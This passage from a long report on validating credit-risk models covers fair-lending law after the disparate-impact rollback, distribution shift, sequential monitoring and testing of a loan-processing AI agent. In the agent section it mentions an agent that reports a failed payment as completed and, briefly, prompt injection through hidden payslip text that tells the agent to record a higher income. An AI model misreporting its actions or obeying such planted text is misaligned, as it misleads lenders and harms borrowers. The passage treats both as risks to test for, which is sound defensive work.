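US law on such gaps has changed a great deal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits, but doesn't mention unintended effects. From 1977, Regulation B recognised claims based on effects (disparate impact), because congressional reports on the legislation supported them. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB then proposed to remove it from Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

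The CFPB argues that laws allowing disparate-impact claims refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase. Opponents reply that Congress banned racial discrimination in credit soon after the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment, and that its committees wanted the credit law to follow that example. Two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law allows such claims, but neither analysed its wording, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

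Lenders remain liable under the credit law if they intentionally use a neutral criterion as a proxy for race. This offers little protection against a boosted model that learns such a proxy from the data without anyone intending it. Commenters told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove for automated credit models. The bureau answered that Congress had chosen not to ban unintended effects, and that liability for them could discourage the use of AI to expand access to credit.

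Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington in May 2026, together with two firms that test lenders' models for bias and have a commercial interest in such tests. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. The losing side in the first case will probably appeal, so a final ruling may take years.

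A US lender's fair-lending duties depend on what it sells and where. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing such claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

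The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB has a similar concern about disparate-impact liability in general. This objection could affect the search for less discriminatory models, because a developer who picks the model with the smallest racial gap is taking race into account. But none of the candidate models needs race as an input, and each treats applicants with the same financial records alike. A lender has a stronger legal position if it chooses among equally accurate models than if it sets a different cut-off for each group.

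Developers who ran fairness tests only when a regulator required them now have less reason under federal law to run them on ordinary consumer loans. State law and the chance that a court will restore the old rule are reasons to continue.

### EU and UK law

European law still covers unintended effects. Under EU directives on race and sex, a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is *indirect discrimination* unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Both directives cover services such as credit, but EU law on age, disability and religion mainly concerns employment, so national laws matter for credit decisions that affect those groups. Neither directive sets a four-fifths rule or any other numerical limit.

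The word "necessary" makes the search for alternatives part of the lender's defence. In the US procedure, the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory model. In Europe, once a claimant has established a disadvantage, the lender has to justify its model, which will be difficult if a similar model with a smaller gap was easily available.

European lenders also have trouble measuring the gap, because data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on race. The EU's AI Act allows providers of credit-scoring and other high-risk systems to process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this doesn't help lenders that never collected the data.

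Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires the lender to show that its practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act covers more traits than the two EU directives, including disability, religion and sexual orientation, but it lets financial firms use age if they assess risk with relevant information from a reliable source. In a 2017 employment case, the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. A refused applicant in Britain would therefore need evidence of the gap, but wouldn't have to work out how the lender's 300 trees produced it.

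## Checking that a guarantee still holds after approval

A model can pass its error and fairness tests and still do badly a year later. The lender's validator used 10,000 held-out loans to calculate an upper limit of 3.8% on the model's error rate. That limit applies to loans drawn from the same population as those 10,000, but next year's borrowers may come from a different population. Testing more loans from the old population would tighten the limit but wouldn't make it apply to the new one.

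### Three ways the population can change

Suppose 80% of the lender's borrowers are employees, of whom 3% default, and 20% are self-employed, of whom 8% default, so the overall default rate is 4%. If the self-employed share doubles to 40%, the overall rate rises to 5%. Statisticians call a change in who applies *covariate shift*. The model's predictions for each type of borrower are still right, although the portfolio is riskier.

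The relationship between traits and default can also change, which is called *concept drift*. If the mix of borrowers stays the same but each group's default rate rises by a quarter, to 3.75% and 10%, the overall rate is again 5%, but this time every prediction is too low. A trait can also lose its meaning. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a new credit provider that checks everyone's record for marketing. A scorecard that treats recent credit enquiries as a warning sign would then rate everyone as riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

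The model itself can cause the remaining kind of change. Once brokers learn that a debt ratio below 0.3 improves the score, they may tell clients to pay off a credit card with money from a relative just before applying. This lowers the recorded ratio without lowering the risk. The lender may also charge more for a loan that the model rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. Neither effect appears in old loans, because the model didn't influence those borrowers. The lender could measure the effect of pricing by giving a random share of borrowers the old interest rates and comparing defaults.

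### The pandemic

In 2020 the usual relation between the economy and recorded defaults did not hold. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) report in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* that US mortgage delinquency fell from 3% to 1.8%, although unemployment reached almost 15%. They estimated the delinquency rate that borrowers' credit profiles and local economic conditions would predict. This estimate peaked at 6.8%, while the actual rate averaged below 2%.

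Forbearance, the temporary suspension of loan payments, explains much of this. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million Americans with loans worth $2.3 trillion entered forbearance. Cherry and colleagues roughly estimate that it was large enough to account for the missing mortgage defaults, though they accept that unemployment benefits also helped.

The meaning of a recorded default, the outcome that models predict, had also changed. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) found that lenders often recorded borrowers who couldn't pay as up to date because they were in forbearance. The combined total of delinquency and forbearance closely followed unemployment. A lender that tested its model on recorded defaults from 2020 would therefore have concluded that its borrowers were unusually safe. Counting everyone in forbearance as a defaulter would also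 have been wrong, since more than 20% of them kept making full payments.

The same policy distorted credit scores, an important input. Scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who took mortgage relief and by 7 for those who didn't, according to a New York Fed analysis covered in Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). The Federal Reserve (2021) cautioned that borrowers who had moved out of the subprime group might be no more creditworthy than before.

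There is less evidence on how much damage this did to banks' models. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, but the survey didn't measure how much accuracy any model lost. The problem looks less widespread in these results than in the 2020 paper by Kurshan and colleagues, where most models had serious trouble. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew add in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (2020) that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

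The 2008 crisis was a more ordinary failure, in which defaults rose with unemployment. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, followed loans from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae for two years, starting a year after each loan was made. The share that fell at least 90 days behind on payments was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010.

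A model may rank borrowers well during an economic crisis but underestimate how many will default. In *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), a deep-learning model's ranking performance stayed stable during the Great Recession, but actual defaults somewhat exceeded its predictions at the height of the recession. A lender that monitored only AUC could miss this error, so it should also check calibration.

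Trying to repair a model by giving it economic data can make its predictions worse. Tan trained models on loans made up to 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009. Adding unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs lowered the AUC by 0.2 points. The trees had learned their cut-offs while unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6%, so they could not distinguish 6% from 10%. Using the same two series to control how the model weighed a borrower's payment history raised the AUC by 1.5 to 2.1 points. On loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company, the gain was 0.6 to 1.3 points. For loans made in 2020 and 2021, the gain was about half a point at Fannie Mae and not clearly above zero at Freddie Mac.

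### What theory can promise about a new population

If only the mix of applicants changes, the validator can reuse the old test loans by weighting them:

> new error = average over old loans of w(x) · error, where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

When the self-employed share goes from 20% to 40%, each self-employed borrower in the test gets a weight of 2 and each employee a weight of 0.75. This weighting reduces the effective sample from 10,000 loans to 8,000. If only 2% of the test loans had gone to self-employed people, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample would be about 1,200. If none had, weighting would not help, and the lender has this problem with applicants it always rejected. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that guarantees for models trained with such weights typically become vacuous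 when the weights have no upper limit.

Researchers have extended reweighting to conformal prediction sets. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out that this method works only if the weights are known or very accurately estimated and the relation between traits and outcome stays the same. Reweighting would not have worked for a loan-default model in 2020, because the same kinds of borrowers had different recorded outcomes than before.

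A validator can compute a worst-case bound without knowing which kind of change occurred, by stating how far the new population may be from the old one and finding the worst result within that range. One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. If this distance is at most five percentage points, the limit on the lender's error rises from 3.8% to 8.8%. A conformal method would have to aim for 95% coverage on the old population to guarantee 90% on the new one.

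Data from before the change can't determine the range, so somebody has to choose it. The rise in Fannie Mae's default rate from 1.3% to 9.8% implies a distance of at least 8.5 points. Allowing for a change that large would raise the lender's limit to 12.3%, which is probably too loose to support an approval.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, try to measure part of the distance instead of assuming it. For a model h from a class H, they prove that

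> new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + ½ · d(old, new) + λ.

Half of d is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often a pair disagrees on old applicants and how often it disagrees on new ones. The lender can estimate it from applications alone, without waiting for defaults. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new populations that any single model in H can achieve. Calculating λ requires outcomes from the new population.

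Suppose the divergence adds three percentage points, and the best single model is wrong on 3.5% of old loans and 4.5% of new ones. Then λ is 8% and the bound is 3.8% + 3% + 8% = 14.8%. Even if nothing had changed, the bound would be 10.8%, because defaults are partly luck and λ counts the unavoidable errors twice. Estimating d adds about 20 percentage points more at 95% confidence, for a class with a VC dimension of only 10 and 100,000 applications from each population.

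The bound is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a number. If the same people apply but a recession doubles their defaults, d, which measures the change in applicants, is zero. Only λ, the combined error of the best single model on both populations, can reflect the change. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that making two populations look alike may not be enough if no model does well on both. The lender has to collect outcomes on new loans to find out whether any model does.

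### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

For many AI models, monitoring stays close to the annual minimum, as Kurshan and colleagues reported in 2020, so changes in the data can go unnoticed for months. More frequent checks create a different problem. If the validator runs an independent test at the 5% level every month for two years and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

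> 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The validator could divide the 5% by 24, but that makes each test much less sensitive and covers only the 24 planned checks. A better solution treats monitoring as a bet against the claim that the model is fine. The validator starts with an imaginary $1 and places bets that are fair or unfavourable if the claim is true. If Mₜ is the money after t outcomes, Ville's inequality gives

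> P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ.

This is because a gambler can't expect to make money from such bets, no matter when they stop. If the validator had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20 and stopped there, they would end with more than the initial $1 on average. The validator can therefore check every day and raise an alarm when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

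Suppose the lender first uses its model for one product, on which it makes 1,000 loans a month, and the claim is that at most 4% default. The validator bets that the rate is 5%. Each default multiplies the money by 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.99. If 46, 55 and 51 borrowers default in three successive groups of 1,000, the money grows to $1.32, then $14, then $60, so the third group triggers the alarm. At a true rate of 5%, triggering the alarm takes about 2,500 loans on average.

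A validator who bets on a default rate of 8% will slowly lose money if the true rate is 5%, and will probably never raise the alarm. Software can avoid this by adjusting the stake as results arrive, provided it sets each stake before seeing the next outcome. The example also assumes that each loan has at most a 4% chance of default, whatever happened to earlier loans. Circumstances that borrowers share, such as a factory closure, can break that assumption, so an alarm may reflect a bad local economy rather than a fault in the model, though the lender would want to know about either.

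Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same idea to detect changes that do harm while ignoring those that don't. They compute an upper limit U on the model's error before launch and a lower limit Lₜ on its error since launch that holds at all times together. The alarm sounds when

> Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the deterioration that the lender will tolerate. If the two limits have error probabilities that add up to δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. In their simulations, a version based on betting needed the fewest examples, but it assumes a constant error rate after launch. For gradual drift, they use a different bound that allows the error rate to vary.

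That version tracks the average error since launch, so a long good period can hide a recent problem. If the error rate is 4% for 24 months and then 6% for six months, the average is only 4.4%. To catch such a problem sooner, the validator can start a new test every month and act on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the protection against false alarms, and at δ = 5% the average wait for one is at least 20 months. To raise that minimum to ten years, the lender would have to set δ at 1/120, and the betting test would then need about 4,000 loans instead of 2,500 to detect a rise from 4% to 5%.

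### Waiting for defaults

These tests control false alarms, but they depend on loan outcomes, which take 12 months to arrive. With 1,000 loans, the standard error of a 4% default rate is 0.62 points, so a single test at the 5% level would detect a rise to 5% less than half the time. The betting test needs two or three months of loans. If the default rate rises to 5% for loans made from January onwards, the alarm will come around March of the following year. By then the lender will have made about 15,000 loans at the higher risk and can expect 150 more defaults than it planned for.

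A lender can detect a rise in defaults sooner by tracking early missed payments. Suppose 3% of borrowers normally miss a payment in their first three months, and this share also rises by a quarter, to 3.75%. The test now needs more loans, about 3,300, because early missed payments are rarer than defaults, but it detects the change after six or seven months instead of 15. The lender is then relying on a stable link between early missed payments and default, which forbearance also broke in 2020.

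In other parts of a bank, staff can check a few cases quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many guessed ones. Suppose a second model guesses which of 50,000 payments were fraudulent, and the fraud model's error rate is 2.0% when measured against those guesses. Investigators then check 500 payments chosen at random. On these 500, the fraud model's error rate is 2.2% against the guesses and 3.2% against the investigators' findings, so the corrected estimate for all payments is 2.0% + (3.2% − 2.2%) = 3.0%.

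The correction removes any systematic error in the second model's guesses, however bad they are. Poor guesses can only make the estimate noisier, and the method limits false alarms without assuming anything about the quality of the guesses. But it needs some true outcomes in every period, and none of the lender's newest loans has a 12-month outcome. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test that needs no outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which are difficult to check. Calibration is also one of the things most likely to have changed in the lender's case.

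### What the population stability index misses

Banks usually fill the gap with the population stability index, which compares today's applicants with those in the development data. The validator sorts applicants into k groups, with shares q₁ to qₖ at development and P₁ to Pₖ now, and computes

> PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ).

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. When the lender's self-employed share doubles from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.196, which counts as a small change, although the overall default rate has risen from 4% to 5%. If both groups' default rates instead rise by a quarter and the mix stays the same, the overall default rate is again 5%, but the index is zero. If online applications go from 50% to 80% of the total, the index is 0.42, which counts as a substantial change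 even if the applicants are no riskier than before.

The rule also ignores sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that chance alone produces larger index values in small samples and when there are more groups. With ten equal groups and 100 new applicants, the index will exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 1,000 applicants, it will exceed 0.017 only about 5% of the time. Replacing the rule with an ordinary significance test creates a problem in large samples, where very small changes can be statistically significant. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

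They suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap between the two distributions. When the lender's share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 40%, the overlap is 80%. This measure still describes only the applicants, so it can't detect a change in how their traits relate to default. People also can't easily judge which changes in the inputs will be harmful. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digit sideways looked harmless to people but reduced the model's accuracy the most.

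If the index is high, the validator should therefore reweight the old test loans and see whether the expected error changes much. The validator should still check actual defaults if the index is low.

### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

Where outcomes arrive quickly, a conformal method can correct itself as the population changes. Gibbs and Candès adjust the target miss rate after every prediction:

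> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where α is the miss rate the user wants, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one interval in ten misses.

Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most

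> (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. After five years of daily predictions (T = 1,250), the limit is 14.5 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is only about 75%. With γ = 0.05, the limit falls to 1.5 points, but the intervals become erratic. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, three misses in a row push αₜ below zero, making the next interval infinitely wide.

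Gibbs and Candès tested the method with γ = 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. The adaptive intervals did well for all 12 stocks, much better than the method's guarantee requires. The paper shows four of the stocks in detail, chosen because fixed intervals clearly failed on them. For these four, the adaptive intervals' coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. One of the four was Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed intervals failed to cover during the 2008 crisis.

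*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is also weaker than ordinary conformal coverage because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Intervals that were too wide in calm years and too narrow in a crisis could satisfy it. A trading desk can use the method because it learns each day's result by the evening, but the lender would be correcting this month's prediction sets for mistakes made on loans from a year ago.

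### Retraining after approval

A retrained model doesn't inherit its predecessor's guarantee, so each version needs a test of its own. Dividing the 5% chance of a false limit equally works for twelve planned versions, but if nobody knows how many there will be, version i can get

> δᵢ = (6/π²) · δ / i².

These shares never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5%, the first version gets 3.0% and the twelfth gets 0.02%. If ten of 1,000 fresh test loans defaulted, the upper limit on the default rate would be 2.6% for the twelfth version, compared with 1.7% for a model tested alone.

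Retraining on data from a crisis can make a model worse. In the mortgage data used by *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024), defaults jumped in 2020, perhaps because the records treated paused payments differently from the records Cherry and colleagues used. Every model in the comparison then predicted very high extreme losses for 2021. In the pandemic test, Tan instead left out all loans made from 2017 to 2019, because the forbearance rules took effect while their defaults were still being observed. A lender that did the same would lose three years of data.

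A model can change without anyone at the bank retraining it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical fund whose trading signal relies on a vendor's language model. If the vendor upgraded the model, the fund's returns could shift without triggering any alert, because no single component would be broken. The lender faces the same risk with a credit score it buys from a vendor. To detect such changes, the lender could store 1,000 old applications, run them through the whole system every day and investigate any output that changes, as long as the vendor lets it resubmit the same records.

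When an alarm sounds, fully retraining the model may mean starting the review again. The lender could ask the committee to approve a simpler correction in advance, such as multiplying every predicted risk by 1.25 if defaults run a quarter above the forecast. This keeps the ranking of applicants and gives the validator only one new number to check, but it works only if risk has risen in the same proportion for everyone. If the default rate has risen from 8% to 13% for the self-employed and stayed at 3% for employees, the overall rate is again 5%. The correction would then overestimate the risk for employees, at 3.75%, and still underestimate it for the self-employed, at 10%.

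## What can be guaranteed for generative and agentic systems

Suppose the lender also wants an AI agent built on a vendor's language model. The agent would read applicants' payslips and bank statements, enter their income and debts into the lender's system, draft refusal letters and pay out approved loans. The boosted model would still predict defaults. The 2026 US guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic systems, so the validator has to decide what to require of the agent.

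The methods that worked for the boosted model fit the agent badly. A test-set bound requires a count of right and wrong answers, but two very different refusal letters can both be acceptable, and reviewers may disagree about a third. A conformal prediction set for a loan contains at most two outcomes, but there are too many possible letters to list. A solver can check whether a score ever falls as income rises, but it can't check whether a letter is accurate, because there is no formula for that.

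The vendor may also change the language model, leaving the lender with test results for a product it no longer uses. Even an unchanged model can read the same payslip differently a second time, because these models usually choose their words partly at random.

The agent's inputs are a further problem, because applicants can upload anything. Someone could hide white text on a payslip telling the agent to record a higher income, which is known as prompt injection. A random sample of last year's payslips may contain no such text. Even if it contains some, a bound from random sampling doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses to make the agent fail.

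### The OCC's examiner framework

The most detailed US text on generative and agentic systems is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. It mainly concerns these systems because the April guidance covers the other models. Following Executive Order 14434, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots.

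The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars, which the lender could apply to its agent like this:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may draft refusals but not set interest rates |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | A misread payslip leads to an unaffordable loan |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An officer approves large payments |
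| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager answers for its use |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps working | Staff can read the documents themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | The validator repeats the tests after each update |

The framework illustrates one way to sort uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The lender should therefore probably rate reading payslips and paying out loans separately, even though the same language model does both.

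Two of the components cover testing and performance monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the right amount of testing may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The distinction matters for the lender because an agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly could still send one very large payment to the wrong recipient.

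The OCC says the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, so the framework doesn't give the lender a failure rate to meet. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency plans to update the framework regularly in response to feedback.

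Examiners will still ask banks about these systems. Reuters, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts (cited in Tolomia, 2026). An opinion article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must face the risks even if the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance.

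By early December 2026, the agencies did not appear to have issued the request for information on AI that they promised in April. Their approach to vendors may also change, since they have proposed new guidance on third-party risk. They have given the industry more time to respond to the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

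### Counting failures on a defined task

The validator can still bound the agent's failure rate on a task with a clear definition of failure. For example, the agent fails at reading income if the monthly figure it records is more than 1% away from the correct one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is

> (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs (p = 0.001), the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% at 2,995 runs. The validator therefore needs 2,995 clean runs on randomly chosen applications to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than once in 1,000. If one run fails, the validator needs about 4,740 runs to make the same claim. An agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still misread about 100 incomes in 100,000 applications.

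Many good agents would not pass this test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs fails half as often as the claim allows, but it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 74%. After a failure, the developers will be tempted to keep testing without fixing the agent. If the validator lets them extend the test to 4,740 runs after a single failure, an agent at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise this figure. The validator should set the number of runs and the permitted failures beforehand, or use a betting test like the one for monitoring defaults.

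The runs also have to be independent. Running the agent 30 times on each of 100 applications gives 3,000 runs, but if the agent always fails or always succeeds on a given application, the 3,000 runs contain no more information than one run per application. The upper limit on the failure rate for new applications would be 3.0%, not 0.1%. Repeated runs show how much the agent's answers vary, but they can't replace a varied sample of documents.

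The answers used to score the agent also need checking. The lender could compare the agent's figures with incomes that its staff recorded in past years, which would make it easy to score thousands of runs. But if staff made a mistake in one of every 200 records, most disagreements between a very reliable agent and the records would be staff errors. Someone would have to examine each disagreement and a sample of the agreements, because staff and agent may have misread the same payslip in the same way.

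If the vendor updates its model four times a year and the lender wants 95% confidence that all four claims are true, each version needs about 4,380 clean runs, or about 17,520 a year. The lender could avoid many of these runs by paying the vendor to keep one version available for longer.

### Tasks with many steps

Failures accumulate when an agent has to complete several steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all of them succeed with probability

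> 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

To complete the whole task 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% at each step.

Steps often aren't independent, because mistakes cluster on the same difficult applications. Suppose the agent never fails on 95% of applications, but the other 5% are blurry scans on which each step fails 20% of the time. Every step still succeeds 99% of the time overall, but the agent completes about 95% of applications instead of the 82% expected if steps were independent. In the worst case, no two failures fall on the same application, so 20 steps that each fail 1% of the time cause 20% of applications to fail. The task's success rate therefore can't be below 80%, provided that the 99% was measured in the running workflow, because step 12 may do worse on step 11's actual output than on clean test inputs.

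Dependence does more damage when one system checks another. Gorman (2026), in *Out-Of-Distribution Checks*, a blog post about software agents, writes the reliability of a step as

> R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P),

where C is the chance that the model gets the step right and P is the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads. With C at 95% and P at 80%, a step is 99% reliable. But if the lender uses the same language model as a checker, it may repeat the mistake of treating a one-off bonus as salary. If P is really 20%, each step is 96% reliable and 20 independent steps succeed together only 44% of the time.

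Gorman argues that automated checks always miss some errors that nobody anticipated, so reliability falls over a long task unless people review the work. This is plausible, but people miss errors too. An officer who approves a hundred payments an hour may catch very few. The lender could measure the share the officer catches by planting known errors among the cases, but this would only test for errors that somebody had anticipated.

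Testing the whole task avoids most of these assumptions. If the agent completes 2,995 randomly chosen applications from start to finish without a failure, the limit of one in 1,000 holds regardless of how the steps depend on each other. The success rates for individual steps are then mainly useful for finding which steps to fix.

The validator has to check more than the agent's final message, however. Vudathala (2026) warns in *Agentic AI Reliability*, a book on testing such systems, that a good final answer doesn't prove the workflow was correct, and recommends checking outcomes against authoritative records. The agent might report that it paid out a loan when the payment had failed, or find the right income after opening another customer's file. The lender should therefore count a run as clean only if the records in its payment system and access logs match what should have happened.

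### Letting the model abstain

An agent that isn't reliable enough on every document may be reliable enough on some of them. The lender can let it abstain, passing a document to a person when the agent's confidence is low. One simple way to measure confidence is to run the model ten times on the same document and count how many runs give the same income.

The validator then has to choose how much agreement to require. Suppose the committee wants at most 2% of the agent's answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence. Staff carefully record the correct income for 2,000 randomly chosen documents, and the validator tests the following rules, starting with the strictest:

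| Runs that must agree | Documents answered | Wrong answers | Observed error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| At least 9 | 1,400 | 14 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| At least 8 | 1,600 | 26 | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The validator stops at the first rule whose limit is above 2% and uses the one before it. The agent then answers 70% of documents and leaves the rest, 30,000 of the lender's 100,000 applications, to staff. The sample is too small to certify the rule that requires eight matching runs, even though its observed error of 1.6% is below 2%.

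Testing several rules on the same documents normally requires a correction for multiple testing. The validator can avoid this by fixing the order of the rules beforehand and stopping at the first failure, even if a later rule would have passed. The validator can then certify a bad rule only if the first bad rule in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

This guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor. If the model confidently repeats the same mistake in all ten runs, the mistakes show up among the labelled documents and the rule fails. The agent then answers few documents, or none. But the 2% is an average over all the answers, so it may not hold for a group such as seasonal workers.

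Some abstention methods instead limit the share of all documents that the agent answers wrongly, which is much easier to do. An agent that answers only 2% of documents and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of just 1% by this measure. A validator who reads "error below 1%" in a vendor's brochure should ask whether that is a share of all documents or only of those the agent answered.

The same approach can work on parts of an answer. Software can split a refusal letter into factual claims and delete those with low confidence, using a cut-off that leaves at least 90% of letters without a false claim. The letters may then be accurate but useless. If the deleted claim was the main reason for the refusal, the lender has not given the applicant an explanation that the law may require.

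### Correcting an AI grader

Staff can check an income figure against a payslip in a minute, but judging a letter takes longer. Many developers therefore use a second language model as a grader. The graders that Lamb and colleagues tested in 2026 were wrong on about 20% of examples, so the validator shouldn't accept a grader's scores without checking them.

As with the fraud model, the validator can correct the grader's average using a random sample checked by people. Suppose the grader flags 6% of 20,000 refusal letters as bad. People and the grader then both check another 1,000 letters. The grader flags 60 of them, but people judge 20 of those 60 to be fine and find ten bad letters that the grader passed. The correction is (10 − 20)/1,000, or −1 percentage point, so the estimated share of bad letters is 5%.

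The grader improves the precision less than one might hope. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

> 1.96 · √( variance of (human − grader) / n + variance of grader / N ),

where n is the number of letters that people judged and N is the number that only the grader judged. Here it is 1.1 percentage points. With the 1,000 human judgements alone, it would be 1.35 points, so the grader has done the work of about 450 extra human judgements.

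A worse grader can do harm. If it disagreed with people on 20% of the letters, the margin would be about 2.8 points, twice as wide as if the lender had ignored the grader. The solution is to give the grader's verdicts a weight w between 0 and 1:

> estimate = average human verdict + w · (grader's average on N letters − grader's average on n letters).

At w = 0 the grader has no influence, and w = 1 gives the ordinary correction. In the example with the better grader, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to just under one point, about the same as with 1,950 human judgements. The software can estimate the best weight from the data, so the lender loses little precision if the grader is useless.

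This method is better for estimating averages than the rate of rare disasters. If people find no bad letters among 1,000 that the grader passed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed bad letters is about 0.3%. To bring that limit below 0.1%, they would have to read 2,995 of those letters and find no bad ones, so the grader saves them no work on this part of the claim.

People also need to agree on what makes a letter bad. If two officers disagree about 5% of letters, an estimate of 5% bad letters partly reflects which officer read them. The committee could first have both officers judge the same 200 letters, then rewrite the instructions until the officers mostly agree.

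### Limits in ordinary software

All these claims about the language model depend on a sample, and none of them covers the applicant who hides instructions in a payslip. A limit in ordinary software can cover that applicant. Suppose the agent can't pay anyone directly and has to send each request to a small payment program, which pays only if

> amount ≤ approved loan amount, account = verified account, and today's total + amount ≤ $3 million.

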